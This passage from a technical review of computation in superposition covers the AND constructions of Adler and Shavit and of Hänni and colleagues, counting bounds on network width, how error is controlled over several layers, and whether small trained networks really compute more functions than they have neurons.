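where x₀ holds the codewords of the active inputs and x₁ those of the true ANDs. On paper, the calculation has five steps.

1. D₀ estimates the value of every input feature.
2. C₀ writes both inputs of each AND to the same new codeword. Every neuron in the codeword for 3 AND 6 receives about 2 if both features are on, 1 if one is on and 0 if neither is.
3. The bias of −1 and the ReLU turn these totals into 1, 0 and 0, so each neuron in the codeword computes the same AND.
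4. D₁ averages the neurons of each codeword to get one estimate for each AND.
5. C₁ writes each AND to a fresh random codeword, ready for the next layer.

The network uses only the merged n × n matrices C₀D₀ and C₁D₁. Together with the ReLUs, they form two ordinary layers. The thresholding described above, which the formula leaves out, cleans the result.

The codeword already represents the AND after step 3, and the last two steps weaken errors in it. Suppose features 3 and 9 are on, and the codewords for their two ANDs share one neuron. That neuron receives 2 and switches on, although neither AND is true. With half a million ANDs in the larger example, the neuron belongs to about 100 codewords, so D₁ gives about 100 ANDs a false value of 0.05. C₁ then spreads these values over roughly 2,000 neurons, replacing an error of 1 on one neuron with errors of 0.05 that thresholding can remove.

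### Output channels and input channels

Adler and Shavit call such codewords output channels, because each belongs to an output of the layer and is where the layer brings together the inputs needed for that output. In the universal AND construction of Hänni and colleagues, the codewords are input channels, because each belongs to an input, whatever the layer does with it.

Output channels work well when each input takes part in few ANDs, because an input must connect to the neurons in the codewords of all its ANDs. In the larger example, an input that takes part in 30 ANDs connects to about 600 of the 100,000 neurons. Two unrelated inputs of this kind share about four neurons by chance, while two inputs of the same AND are meant to share 20. If each input took part in 300 ANDs, two unrelated inputs would share about 360 neurons, far more than the intended 20. The paper therefore uses output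 channels only for inputs that take part in at most about the fourth root of the number of ANDs, which is 32 for a million ANDs.

Input channels suit inputs used in many ANDs, because any two codewords already overlap and another AND needs no new connections. But each input must activate many more neurons, so the layer can handle fewer inputs. When an AND combines a rarely used input with a frequently used one, Adler and Shavit usually keep the frequent input's random codeword and route the rare input to some of the neurons in that codeword. For inputs that take part in more than √m′ of the m′ ANDs, they add a neuron that detects when two such inputs are on and switches off that block of the layer, because interference would otherwise make many false ANDs look true. A different block computes the AND of those two inputs.

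The two groups' methods are more alike than this contrast suggests. To compute only a chosen list of ANDs, Hänni and colleagues too give each pair of inputs its own random set of neurons, and they split the list according to how often the inputs recur. Both groups also take the wide matrix that reads superposed inputs and merge it into the layer's weights.

### What the running network holds

The activations of n neurons are n numbers. In the larger example, 100,000 numbers determine all million entries of Dx, so the entries cannot vary independently. Those numbers are more than enough to specify which two of a million features are on, but the layer has no separate quantity for each feature, so a ReLU cannot act on one feature's estimate alone. Adler and Shavit mention this restriction. They can apply a ReLU to a compressed vector, but applying one to an uncompressed vector would take m units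 rather than n.

This restriction limits how narrow the layer can be. If the million features had only 10,000 neurons, still with 20 to a codeword, rounding the million estimates would still identify an active feature, because another codeword would almost never share ten neurons with it. A network with a million additional units could do this rounding, rearrange the clean values and compress them again. CPD has to pass the errors on. About 40,000 features would have a false value of 0.05, and writing them all would add about 4 to the average neuron, where the signal is only 1. A bias could subtract the average, but the scatter from neuron to neuron would still be about 0.45, so many neurons would end up on the wrong side of any threshold. Adler and Shavit say this leftover error prevents a much narrower layer from doing the task. A network that unpacked its features could use far shorter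 activation vectors between layers, but it would need a very wide layer in the middle.

### Three meanings of unpacking

Unpacking in the strict sense gives each feature its own unit, whose activation is the feature's value. The storage network of Elhage and colleagues does this at its output, where a ReLU acts on one number per feature. Hänni and colleagues define a class of read-offs this way, with one neuron per feature. The small trained network in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) returns a separate value for each of 100 features, but only after its 50 neurons have applied their ReLUs. It therefore unpacks the results of the computation rather than its inputs.

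A layer unpacks features in a weaker sense if its designer derives the weights from a matrix with one row per feature. D is such a matrix, and so is the read-off matrix that Hänni and colleagues multiply into their weights when the inputs are superposed.

People may also use "unpacking" to mean cleaning up the activations, which makes every codeword exact again but leaves the features superposed. Unlike the wide matrix, this clean-up happens in the running network. Adler and Shavit do it with the thresholding layers. Hänni and colleagues describe their version as reading each feature, writing its codeword and rounding each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. When the network runs, one merged matrix does the reading and writing, and only the rounding is separate. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with error-correction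 layers, while Adler and Shavit threshold after each stage.

| Construction | A unit for each feature | A wide matrix in the derivation | Clean-up without widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage network of Elhage and colleagues | at the output | yes, and the network uses it | no |
| Universal AND, separate inputs | the inputs arrive that way | none needed | no |
| Universal AND, superposed inputs | no | yes, merged | no |
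| Deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues | no | yes, merged | yes, by rounding |
| Rearrangements and ANDs of Adler and Shavit | no | yes, merged | yes, by thresholding |

The constructions that take superposed inputs all compute directly on the overlapping codewords, without giving each feature its own unit before the nonlinear step.

### Does the factorisation make unpacking real?

One can object that the wide matrix matters more than this suggests. The merged matrix in the larger example has ten billion entries, which would look like noise without the factors C, P and D. These factors explain why each entry has its value and how it would change if the layer had to rearrange the features differently. If the best explanation of the weights refers to an unpacking step, it seems arbitrary to deny that the step is real.

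In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) apply this idea to trained networks and find that some of them use output channels. They propose that a trained weight matrix W is approximately a product CD, in which D decompresses the previous layer's features and C, with the bias and the ReLU, computes the new ones and compresses them. They consider these factors "intrinsic" to the trained weights, unlike the parts of a separate network that a researcher trains afterwards to interpret the first.

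One test of the idea uses small networks that learn to detect whether at least one of eight ANDs of 16 inputs is true. A linear embedding C₀ mixes the inputs before they reach the first layer. The trained weights W look random, but the product WC₀ shows clear codewords. In one network, the largest raw weights of neuron 3 were in columns 2 and 15, which gives no indication of what the neuron computes. The product showed that it contributes to 2 AND 12 and to 0 AND 9.

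This is good evidence that one should analyse the weights in terms of features, but it isn't evidence of decompression. WC₀ is the product of two matrices that the network applies, and its columns show how strongly each feature drives each neuron. The calculation never uses D. The embeddings in this test were also square matrices (a Hadamard matrix, whose columns are at right angles, and a symmetric random one), so the 16 inputs had 16 dimensions and weren't superposed. D therefore had no larger set of features to recover.

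A simpler description of the same facts is that the layer turns each incoming codeword into a new one. In an AND layer, for instance, C₀D₀ sends the codewords of features 3 and 6 to the same set of neurons. This description accounts for the weights as well as the factorisation does, without an intermediate list.

A further difficulty is that a matrix has many factorisations. For any invertible m × m matrix A, CPD also equals (CPA)(A⁻¹D), and A can mix the features in any way. The ReLU gives the neurons a privileged basis, but no ReLU acts between D and C, so nothing in the running layer singles out the axes of the wide space.

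The four-neuron layer has a simple alternative description, which treats neurons 1 and 2 as one half and neurons 3 and 4 as the other. According to the rows of CPD, each neuron takes its own value, adds the total of the other half and subtracts 1. If both active neurons are in the same half, the activity moves to the other half, and if they are in different halves, it stays where it is. This procedure needs two totals, whereas the designer's derivation needs six estimates. Both accounts are equally correct, but in this one the layer appears to summarise its input rather than unpack it.

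It is still reasonable to prefer the features as a description, because D produces values near 0 or 1 on the inputs that actually occur. A typical choice of A turns those values into a meaningless mixture. But this reason depends on which inputs occur and how the previous layer encodes them, and W does not contain that information.

Adler and colleagues need the same facts. Their method works for the first layer because they know the embedding. For later layers, they would have to infer D from the previous layer's codewords after a bias and a ReLU have altered the activations. They leave this problem open. They suggest, among other options, taking D from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions out of many. However, Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score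 almost as well on several evaluations as fully trained ones. A wide decoder can therefore perform well even if the original network does not contain it, explicitly or implicitly.

The factorisation also doesn't determine the order in which a machine computes. A program could unpack the features by multiplying x by D, storing the million estimates, and only then applying P and C. A program that uses the merged matrix gives the same output without unpacking them, just as Watt's governor controls an engine without calculating a correction.

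## How many functions can a network of a given size compute this way?

A network with n neurons per layer can compute at most about n²/log n chosen functions, provided it has a fixed number of layers and stores each weight with fixed precision. Adler and Shavit derive this limit with a counting argument, without analyzing interference. The weights have to specify which functions the network computes, and each layer has only about n² weights.

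### The counting argument

If an architecture can compute any function in a family, and only its parameters (the weights and biases) determine which one, then different functions need different parameter settings. Since b bits can encode only 2ᵇ settings, the parameters need at least log₂ N bits to cover a family of N functions. A few of the functions may have shorter descriptions, but there are too few short bit strings to describe most of them. The argument doesn't depend on how the network computes, so it holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections.

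The relevant family is all ordered lists of m′ ANDs, each of two features out of m. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so specifying one pair takes about 39 bits, and specifying a list of a million takes about 39 million. Even if the pairs on the list are already known, the outputs could come in m′! orders. Since log₂(m′!) is roughly m′ log₂(m′/e), specifying the order alone takes about 18.5 million bits. In general, the number of bits required grows as m′ log m′.

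A weight matrix between two layers of n neurons has n² entries. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, n² must grow at least as fast as m′ log m′, so n must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). At 8 bits per weight, storing 39 million bits takes one matrix with 2,200 neurons per layer, or four matrices with 1,100 neurons per layer. A design with a separate neuron for each AND would use a million neurons.

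Adler and Shavit's own construction, which routes inputs to shared codewords, needs on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons. That exceeds the minimum by a factor of √(log m′), or about 4 for a million ANDs, ignoring constants. Most entries of the construction's matrices are small whole-number multiples of a single value, so a variable-length code can store them in a constant number of bits on average. The construction therefore doesn't rely on very precise weights to get around the limit.

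The match is this close only when at most two features are active. To handle three, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network and assign the features to them at random, so that every pair of active features appears in some copy without the third. With v active features, a random assignment separates a given pair from all the others only about once in 2ᵛ⁻¹ tries, so the width grows by a factor of about v2ᵛ log m. For 20 active features, v2ᵛ is about 21 million, which would cancel any reduction in width in a network of realistic size. The lower bound doesn't rise in this way, so the width actually needed for more active features could be much smaller.

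### Storing takes less width than computing

Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing functions of them. If the number of active features is fixed, a layer needs only about log m dimensions to store m features, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the layer's width. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that this remains true even if each feature has to be recovered by a weighted sum. Doubling the width of a layer roughly squares the number of features it can store, but only about quadruples the number of chosen functions it can compute.

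The difference arises because activations represent a single input, while weights determine the response to every input. If two of a million features are on, the activations only have to encode which pair it is, which takes 39 bits. The weights of a network that computes a million chosen ANDs have to encode which million pairs were chosen.

The comparison makes computation look a little worse than it should, because the figure for storage leaves out the read-offs. A layer with exponentially many features has exponentially many read-off vectors, and a network that did something different with each feature would need weights for all of them, even though the narrow layer uses fewer activations.

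### Networks that make mistakes

Allowing the network to make random mistakes doesn't weaken the bound. If each answer is right with a probability above one half, we can run the network repeatedly and take the most common answer.

Permanent mistakes on some inputs are harder to deal with. If the network is allowed an error on one input, the same parameters can count as computing two functions that differ only on that input. Adler and Shavit therefore count only collections of functions in which every pair differs on more than twice the fraction of inputs that the network may get wrong. The function the network actually computes is then closer to the intended one than to any other in the collection, just as a slightly garbled message in an error-correcting code is closest to the original.

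The argument for ANDs uses a fixed list of pairs and one test input for each pair, with only that pair switched on. Different orders of the outputs give different answers on these inputs. If the network may fail on 10% of the inputs, at least (0.8m′)! orders still differ enough to need different networks. Allowing these failures lowers the requirement for a million ANDs from 18.5 million bits to 14.5 million.

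The result depends on this choice of test inputs. If we tested all 500 billion inputs with two active features, a network that always returned zero would need no parameters and would be wrong on only 1 in 500,000. A low error rate on typical inputs is therefore poor evidence that a network computes the functions.

### Why universal AND needs fewer neurons

Universal AND seems to violate the bound. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so m′ is 500 billion and √(m′ log m′) is 4.4 million neurons before constants. But in the random design of Hänni and colleagues, with a connection probability of 0.1, about 2,700 neurons are enough to reduce the expected number of pairs without a codeword to one.

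Adler and Shavit's count of parameter bits doesn't depend on how the network represents its inputs and outputs, so their objection that the original notes on universal AND didn't superpose them can't be the whole explanation. It also doesn't matter that the universal AND layer gives approximate answers because, as Shi and colleagues point out, applying a threshold makes any read-off with an error below one half exact.

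The more important difference is that universal AND is one fixed function, so nobody has to specify which pairs to compute. Under Adler and Shavit's bound for unordered lists, choosing a million pairs out of 500 billion takes about 20 million bits, but choosing all of them takes none because there is only one way to do it. This is why a designer can draw the weights of a universal AND layer at random, before deciding which ANDs to use.

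With a universal AND layer, the read-offs specify which ANDs are chosen. Getting a particular million ANDs in a particular order takes a million read-offs, and each one has to identify its pair. That takes 39 bits per read-off, or 39 million bits in total, which is the number the counting argument requires. The read-offs don't count toward the layer's width because they are not neurons in it. If the next layer packs the chosen ANDs into n neurons again, its weights have to encode the list of ANDs, so the bound applies to those weights.

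The bound is therefore hard to apply to a trained network, which also computes one fixed function. A particular list of ANDs might follow a simple pattern that takes few bits to describe. Adler and Shavit reply that the bound concerns the range of functions an architecture can learn before training selects one. They suggest that a language model might learn a different function each time it is trained on the same text with the words shuffled into a different order. If so, the argument would give a minimum number of parameters that grows with the length of the text, but they don't prove that the functions would differ enough.

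They also interpret the bound as a limit on how far engineers can compress a model without losing accuracy. Shi and colleagues object that this interpretation first requires showing that the model's task resembles the families in the theorem.

### Reading every AND from one stored vector

The counting bound limits the number of weights. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, another version of *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead determine precisely how many dimensions a stored vector needs for units to read every pairwise AND from it, when features have random directions. As before, each pair has its own unit, which compares the sum of two readings with a threshold. The number of dimensions needed depends on whether that threshold is fixed or optimised and on what counts as success.

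One criterion requires the expected number of wrong ANDs per input to approach zero. The other, reliability, requires the probability of any wrong AND to approach zero. The table gives the number of dimensions at which each criterion begins to hold when k of m features are active, along with its value for m = 1,000,000 and k = 20. λ₁ stands for √(2 ln k), which is 2.45 in this example, and λ₀ stands for √(2 ln(m − k)), which is 5.26.

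| Criterion | Threshold fixed at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) ≈ 5,380 | 2k(√2 λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² ≈ 3,430 |
| Reliability | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² ≈ 4,750 | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² ≈ 3,180 |

The reliability formulas follow from the worst readings on a typical input. Interference gives each reading a random error of about √(k/d), where d is the number of dimensions. The largest error is about λ₁√(k/d) among the active features and λ₀√(k/d) among the inactive ones. When only one of an AND's two features is on, their readings therefore add up to at most about 1 + (λ₁ + λ₀)√(k/d). Keeping this sum below 3/2 gives the reliability formula for the fixed threshold.

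The reading for a true AND is at least about 2 − 2λ₁√(k/d), the sum of the two lowest active readings. This is farther from the threshold than the highest false reading is, so raising the threshold helps. The best threshold in the example is about 1.61. A suitable threshold exists as long as the highest false reading is below the lowest true one, which requires d to be greater than about k(3λ₁ + λ₀)².

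The expected number of errors is a stricter criterion because errors cluster, so a few inputs with very many errors can dominate the average. Li and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴ and got every AND right on all 4,096 inputs they drew, but the exact expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ per input. The average number of errors in a sample can therefore be far below the expected number.

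The average fraction of wrong ANDs, by contrast, makes a layer look better than it is. With 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, at the width where reliability begins to appear, 85% of inputs had at least one wrong AND. Yet the expected fraction of wrong ANDs was only about 7 × 10⁻²², because nearly all pairs have both features off and are easy to get right. This fraction approaches zero once d is large compared with k, however many features there are.

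The four figures for a million features illustrate asymptotic results and are not safe design widths. At 5,380 dimensions with the threshold fixed at 3/2, a normal approximation still gives about 0.1 wrong ANDs per input. The formulas also overstate the typical extremes among only 20 active features. With the adjusted values that Li and colleagues use for finite sizes, the transition to reliability at the best threshold is centred near 1,880 dimensions instead of 3,180. But in their simulations with 1,024 active features, only about 15% of inputs had no errors at the central width, and their formula gives 1.54 times that width for a success rate of 99%.

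The estimates also assume that the vector contains nothing else. Other active features add interference even if no unit reads them. If the 20 features are a quarter of those active, all four widths quadruple.

These results measure shared storage rather than shared neurons, because reading all pairs of a million features takes 500 billion units. Those units have more than enough weights to specify the functions, so the results are compatible with the counting bound.

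Features can also be stored more compactly than with random directions. Li and colleagues describe a code that uses 2k numbers for k active features, or 40 numbers for 20. It numbers the features and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that is zero at the number of each active feature and at least 1 at the number of every other feature. A unit can then test whether two features are both active by adding the polynomial's values at their numbers and checking whether the sum is below one half. But for a million features, the coefficients can reach about 10²⁴⁰, and a tiny relative error in them would ruin the answer. Random directions require the larger widths in the table, but their readings tolerate some noise.

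Unpacking the features first would allow a narrower stored vector. If a separate unit detected whether each feature was on and later units combined those clean outputs, the vector would need k(λ₁ + λ₀)² dimensions by the same first-order formulas, or about 1,190 in the example. Direct reading needs 3,180 because it adds two noisy readings before applying a threshold, so their errors combine. Unpacking requires an extra million units in the example, and its advantage shrinks as the total number of features grows relative to the number active.

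## How is interference kept from growing over several layers?

Most of the results so far concern a single layer, where a small error in a read-off does little harm because no later layer uses it. In a deeper network, the next layer takes these read-offs and their errors as input. An AND neuron that adds two read-offs can pass on the sum of their errors, so in the worst case each layer of ANDs doubles the error.

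Better feature directions can't solve this problem, because they can't reduce the initial error to zero. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves that if a layer stores many more features than its d dimensions, some linear read-off must be wrong by about 1/√d or more, even when only one feature is active. With 1,000 dimensions, that is about 0.03. After doubling five times, the error is about 1, which is the difference between true and false. A deep network therefore has to remove errors as it computes.

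### Rounding between layers

If every feature is either true or false, each activation has only two possible correct values, so a network can push it back to the nearer one. Adler and Shavit's thresholding layers restore the exact values, so a network can chain any number of stages without accumulating error.

The rounding layer of Hänni and colleagues gives every feature a new random codeword. Each feature connects to each of the d neurons with probability 1/√(ds), where s is the largest number of features that can be active together. Each connection has a weight of +1 or −1, chosen at random. A neuron adds up the read-offs of its features with these signs and rounds the total to a whole number between −2 and 2. One step of the rounding function is

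3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)),

which is 0 for x up to 1/3 and 1 from 2/3 upward. Four such steps, made from eight ReLUs, remove any error smaller than 1/3.

Suppose two million features share a million neurons and four features are active. Each feature connects to about 500 neurons, and each neuron to about 1,000 features. If every read-off has an error of 0.002, the errors in a neuron's total partly cancel and typically come to 0.002 × √1,000 ≈ 0.06, which rounding removes. The new codewords then introduce new errors, because an inactive feature shares about one of its 500 neurons with the active features. Its new read-off therefore has an error of about 1/500, which is again 0.002.

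If the incoming errors were 0.01, the typical total would be about 0.3, and nearly a third of the neurons would round to the wrong number. The layer can therefore correct errors only if they are already tiny. Hänni and colleagues estimate that an AND layer leaves an error of about s/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. In this example that is 0.004, which is close to the limit even with a million neurons.

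The same calculation gives the number of features the method can handle. With s fixed, each neuron connects to about m/√d of the m features. Their errors are at least about 1/√d each, so with random signs the total is at least about √(m/√d)/√d. This total stays below 1/3 only if m is below about d^(3/2), so the width d must be at least about m^(2/3).

When at most two features are active, Adler and Shavit's much shorter codewords need only √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors. Longer codewords make each read-off more accurate, but each neuron then adds up many more of them.

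### Deep logic circuits

Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with rounding layers to prove a theorem about logic circuits with L layers of m gates, where each gate has at most two inputs. The theorem covers only inputs for which at most s values are true at each layer of the circuit. A network of width about m^(2/3)s² and depth 2L can compute the circuit's outputs to within a small error on all but a negligible fraction of these inputs. L can grow as any fixed power of m.

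The condition on sparsity matters because the number of true ANDs can grow much faster than the number of active features. If 20 features out of a million are active, 190 pairwise ANDs are true. Li and colleagues calculate that if K of N outputs are true and each has its own random direction, reading them all with a simple threshold requires about 8K ln N dimensions. These ANDs would require about 41,000 dimensions, compared with about 5,400 for reading every AND from the original features. A circuit that keeps few gates on at each layer avoids this growth.

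The proof of the theorem is a short sketch that alternates the two kinds of layer but doesn't track the error through a full cycle. The result used for the rounding layer assumes that s grows no faster than a power of log m, although the factor s² in the theorem suggests a wider range. The appendix also contains unfinished notes, including "check if this bound correct for Azuma inequality" in a passage about another version of the AND layer. The approach is plausible, but the theorem needs a complete proof before anyone relies on its exact width.

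### Many small networks in a large one

Hänni and colleagues see weak signs of rounding in the language model GPT-2 small, but rounding works only if the correct values come from a short list. Linsefors and Bushnaq allow the values to be any numbers. They start with T small ReLU networks, each with d neurons per layer, and build one large network with D neurons per layer that can run them all. D is smaller than Td, so the small networks have to share neurons. At most z small networks are active on any input, and all the neurons of an inactive network should be zero.

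For each small network t, an embedding matrix Eₜ copies each of its neurons onto S neurons of the large network. An unembedding matrix Uₜ = Eₜᵀ/S reads the values back by averaging the copies. If wₜ stands for the small network's own weights, the weights of a large layer are

W = Σₜ Eₜ wₜ Uₜ,

where Uₜ reads from the previous layer and Eₜ writes to the current one. As in the AND constructions, the designer merges these matrices before the network runs, so the large network never restores the small networks' activations separately.

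To limit interference, Linsefors and Bushnaq divide each large layer into d blocks. The first neuron of every small network goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. Within a block, any two small networks share at most one neuron, so an inactive network picks up at most 1/S of an active one's activation. They also reshuffle the assignments at every layer, because otherwise the same networks would keep interfering with one another.

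They divide the remaining error into three terms. Embedding overlap error occurs when active networks spill over into others that share their neurons, and its typical size in an inactive network is √(zd/D). Propagation error is error from the previous layer that passes through the weights into the next. ReLU activation error occurs when interference wrongly turns a neuron on or off. It adds nothing to their estimate because they already count all of the interference that causes it.

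Propagation error is the most serious kind because an inactive network's weights are still part of W. Without protection, the weights of all T networks would carry error forward, and it would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. This factor exceeds 1 whenever the small networks have more neurons in total than the large one.

Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore require inactive networks to output zero when their inputs are small. A negative bias can do this, since ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero for every x up to 0.5. Neurons that serve only inactive networks then stay at zero and pass nothing on, so errors in inactive networks don't build up. Errors can still pass through the neurons of active networks, which have to transmit the signal. The typical error in an active network at layer l is therefore about √((l − 1)zTd²/D²) from the second layer onward.

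Suppose 5,000 small networks, each with 10 neurons per layer, share a large network with 10,000 neurons per layer. Only 1,000 would fit without sharing neurons. If three of the small networks are active and a normal signal has size 1, the formulas give the following typical errors in an active network, ignoring constant factors.

| Layer | Inactive networks ignore small inputs | Inactive networks pass errors on |
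|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.37 |

If every small network has to work on every input, the largest error matters more than the typical one. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate the largest error at about √(z²Td² log T)/D. It stays small only if T is at most about D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors. This agrees with the counting argument, since T small networks have Td² weights per layer and the large network has D².

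In the example, D²/(z²d²) is about 111,000, but the usable number of small networks is much smaller. With 5,000, the largest error is about 0.6. Keeping it to 0.2 would limit the number to about 680, fewer than the 1,000 that fit without sharing. Sharing has an advantage only in wider networks, because the limit with sharing grows roughly as D², while the limit without it grows as D.

Linsefors and Bushnaq expect any design that works over several layers to confine each small network to a small fraction of the neurons, because any connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. Confining the small networks this way might also make the large network easier to take apart.

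### The mistake in the 2024 version

In *Circuits in Superposition*, which describes the earlier version of this design, Bushnaq and Mendel reached a similar limit with calculations that work for only one layer. They assigned the small networks to random overlapping subspaces, so each active network slightly disturbed all the others. They required the small networks to tolerate noise but did not require inactive ones to block it.

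Their equation for a layer's input includes the error left by the previous layer, but their error analysis estimates only the new interference. A comment under the post confirms their result for one layer but reports that the noise then grows too much from layer to layer. In August 2025, they added a note that some of the mathematics was wrong. This did not change their main conclusion that the number of small networks can grow with the number of weights in the large network instead of its number of neurons.

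### A test with hand-coded weights

Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the revised design by setting a network's weights by hand. Each small network receives a two-dimensional vector of length 1 and rotates it by its own fixed angle, five times in all. A plain rotation doesn't ignore small inputs, because it turns a small error into another error of the same size. They therefore gave each small network an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the network is active and 0 if it isn't. If r is a coordinate of the rotated vector, the small network computes

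ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

This equals r when α is 1, and it equals 0 for every r up to 1 when α is 0. Two more neurons pass α to the next layer through a step function that removes errors below 0.25.

The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and ran 557 small networks with four neurons each. Only 250 would have fit without sharing neurons. Each small neuron had six copies, and 557 was the most small networks that the method of assigning neurons could place under the one-shared-neuron rule. An error of 1 counted as failure, because always guessing the zero vector would do equally well.

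| Active small networks | Rotations with an average error below 1 | Rotations with every error below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

Linsefors and Bushnaq's formula greatly underestimates these errors in the later layers because it assumes that inactive networks stay off. With one active network, it predicts a mean squared error of about 0.03 after the fifth rotation, but the measured error was at least 1. Once the error in an on-indicator exceeds 0.25, it passes through the step function and starts to switch on neurons that should be off. These neurons let through more noise, which switches on still more neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this feedback a "seizure".

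They report that the theory works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. At the size they tested, this allows 250 small networks, the same number that would fit without sharing. The test therefore confirms the error calculation only where this network gains nothing from superposition. Wider networks should have more room, but the test doesn't show this.

The design isn't the best for this task. The same networks stay active throughout, so the large network could instead store the on-indicators at the start and copy them from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq wanted to test a general method that could also work when later layers decide which networks to use. They also suggest adding layers that only remove errors. These layers could correct the on-indicators, but they could correct the rotating vectors only if the designer limited them to a fixed set of angles.

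### A design without errors

*Ping Pong Computation in Superposition* avoids interference entirely by letting only one small network be active. It divides a layer of D neurons into D/d blocks of d neurons each and identifies each small network by a pair of blocks (i, j). With 1,024 neurons and blocks of eight, there are 128 blocks and 128² = 16,384 pairs, so the large network can hold that many small networks.

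The input contains the data, which start in block i, and labels for blocks i and j. The label for j applies a large negative bias to every other block, so only block j can be active in the next layer. Only this small network uses the weights from i to j at that layer, so block j computes the small network's first layer exactly. The following layer sends the result back to block i through another set of weights, and the data continue to alternate between the two blocks. Running a small network with L layers takes L + 2 layers, because loading the input and returning the output take one layer each.

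The labels need extra neurons, which bring the width to 1,159 in this example. An earlier version with 1,280 neurons ran 16,384 random small networks, each with a single layer. The output has the same format as the input, so repeating the step should also work for deeper networks.

The design doesn't extend directly to two active networks, because both destination blocks would be open and each would receive data from both starting blocks. Another objection, raised in the discussion under the post, is that a designer who can freely choose the input encoding can hide information about the small networks in it, although a real network would have to store that information somewhere. Requiring the small networks to be very deep relative to the large network's width reduces this problem. The labels also determine in advance which small network will run, whereas Linsefors and Bushnaq expect that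 in a real network this would depend on what earlier layers compute.

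## Do small networks learn to compute in superposition?

A designer can choose weights that let a layer compute more functions than it has neurons, but training might never find such weights. Small networks are a good place to look for them because researchers know exactly which functions each network is supposed to compute. Several of these networks learn to share neurons in roughly the same way as the hand-designed ones. Whether they do depends largely on the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and especially on how it weighs a few large errors against many small ones.

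### Absolute values

Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a network of 40 neurons trained to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can compute only 20 of the absolute values exactly. When the features were often active, each neuron responded to a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons responded to several. In one recurring arrangement, a neuron responded to two features unequally, so that one strongly interfered with the other's output but the reverse interference was weak. Another neuron suppressed the strong interference.

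The experiment doesn't show how much of the computation the 40 neurons performed. The output layer also applied a ReLU to each of the 100 features, which could remove negative interference. The loss weighted some features more than others, so the network could neglect those with low weights.

### One hundred ReLUs from 50 neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed a cleaner task in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method of splitting a network's weights into components. Their network has 100 inputs. Most are zero, and the others take random values between −1 and 1. For each input x, the network has to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection, a path around the neurons, carries x to the output, so the network's 50 neurons only have to supply the 100 ReLU values. The output layer has no ReLUs.

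The baseline is a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50 features. Ignoring a feature causes no error when its value is negative, because its ReLU is then zero. When the value is positive, the squared error is x², which averages 1/3. The average error for an active ignored feature is therefore 1/6. Half the features are ignored, so the overall average is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached an error of about 0.06 and handled all 100 features about equally well. Braun and colleagues concluded that it seemed to compute more ReLUs than it had neurons.

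Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the design. The network gives each input a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions and reads the outputs along the same directions. Two of these directions typically overlap by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore carries each input to its own output but also adds a little of it to the other 99. The neurons have to cancel these additions as well as compute the ReLUs, so their real target is

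ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M holds the overlaps with their signs reversed.

The network beats the baseline only because it has additions to cancel. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the trained network did no better than 0.083 on sparse inputs. When they filled M with random numbers, the advantage returned, and it grew with the size of those numbers up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. To test whether the mixing merely helped training find a good solution, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training it with the mixing removed. The loss immediately rose to the baseline.

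Shi and colleagues point out that these results come from single training runs without error bars. But a short calculation predicts the most important result, that the advantage disappears without mixing, so that result doesn't depend on luck in training.

### Why squared error doesn't reward sharing

Suppose there are one neuron and two features, and one feature is active at a time with the value 1. The neuron can respond only to feature 1, or it can respond to both features and send half its activation to each output.

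| | Neuron serves feature 1 only | Neuron serves both at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when feature 1 is active | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Errors when feature 2 is active | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Average sum of squared errors | ½ | ½ |
| Average sum of fourth powers | ½ | ⅛ |

Squared error rates the two solutions as equally good. The fourth power, which penalises large errors much more heavily, strongly favours sharing.

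The same applies to 50 neurons and 100 features. The network has no biases, so its response to a single positive feature is proportional to the feature's value. The 100 output vectors it produces when each feature in turn has the value 1 therefore describe all these responses. These vectors pass through 50 neurons, so they span at most 50 dimensions, whereas the 100 correct vectors span 100. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared errors must then add up to at least 50, which is the total for the network that ignores half the features. No arrangement of 50 neurons can therefore get below 0.083 on inputs with one active feature.

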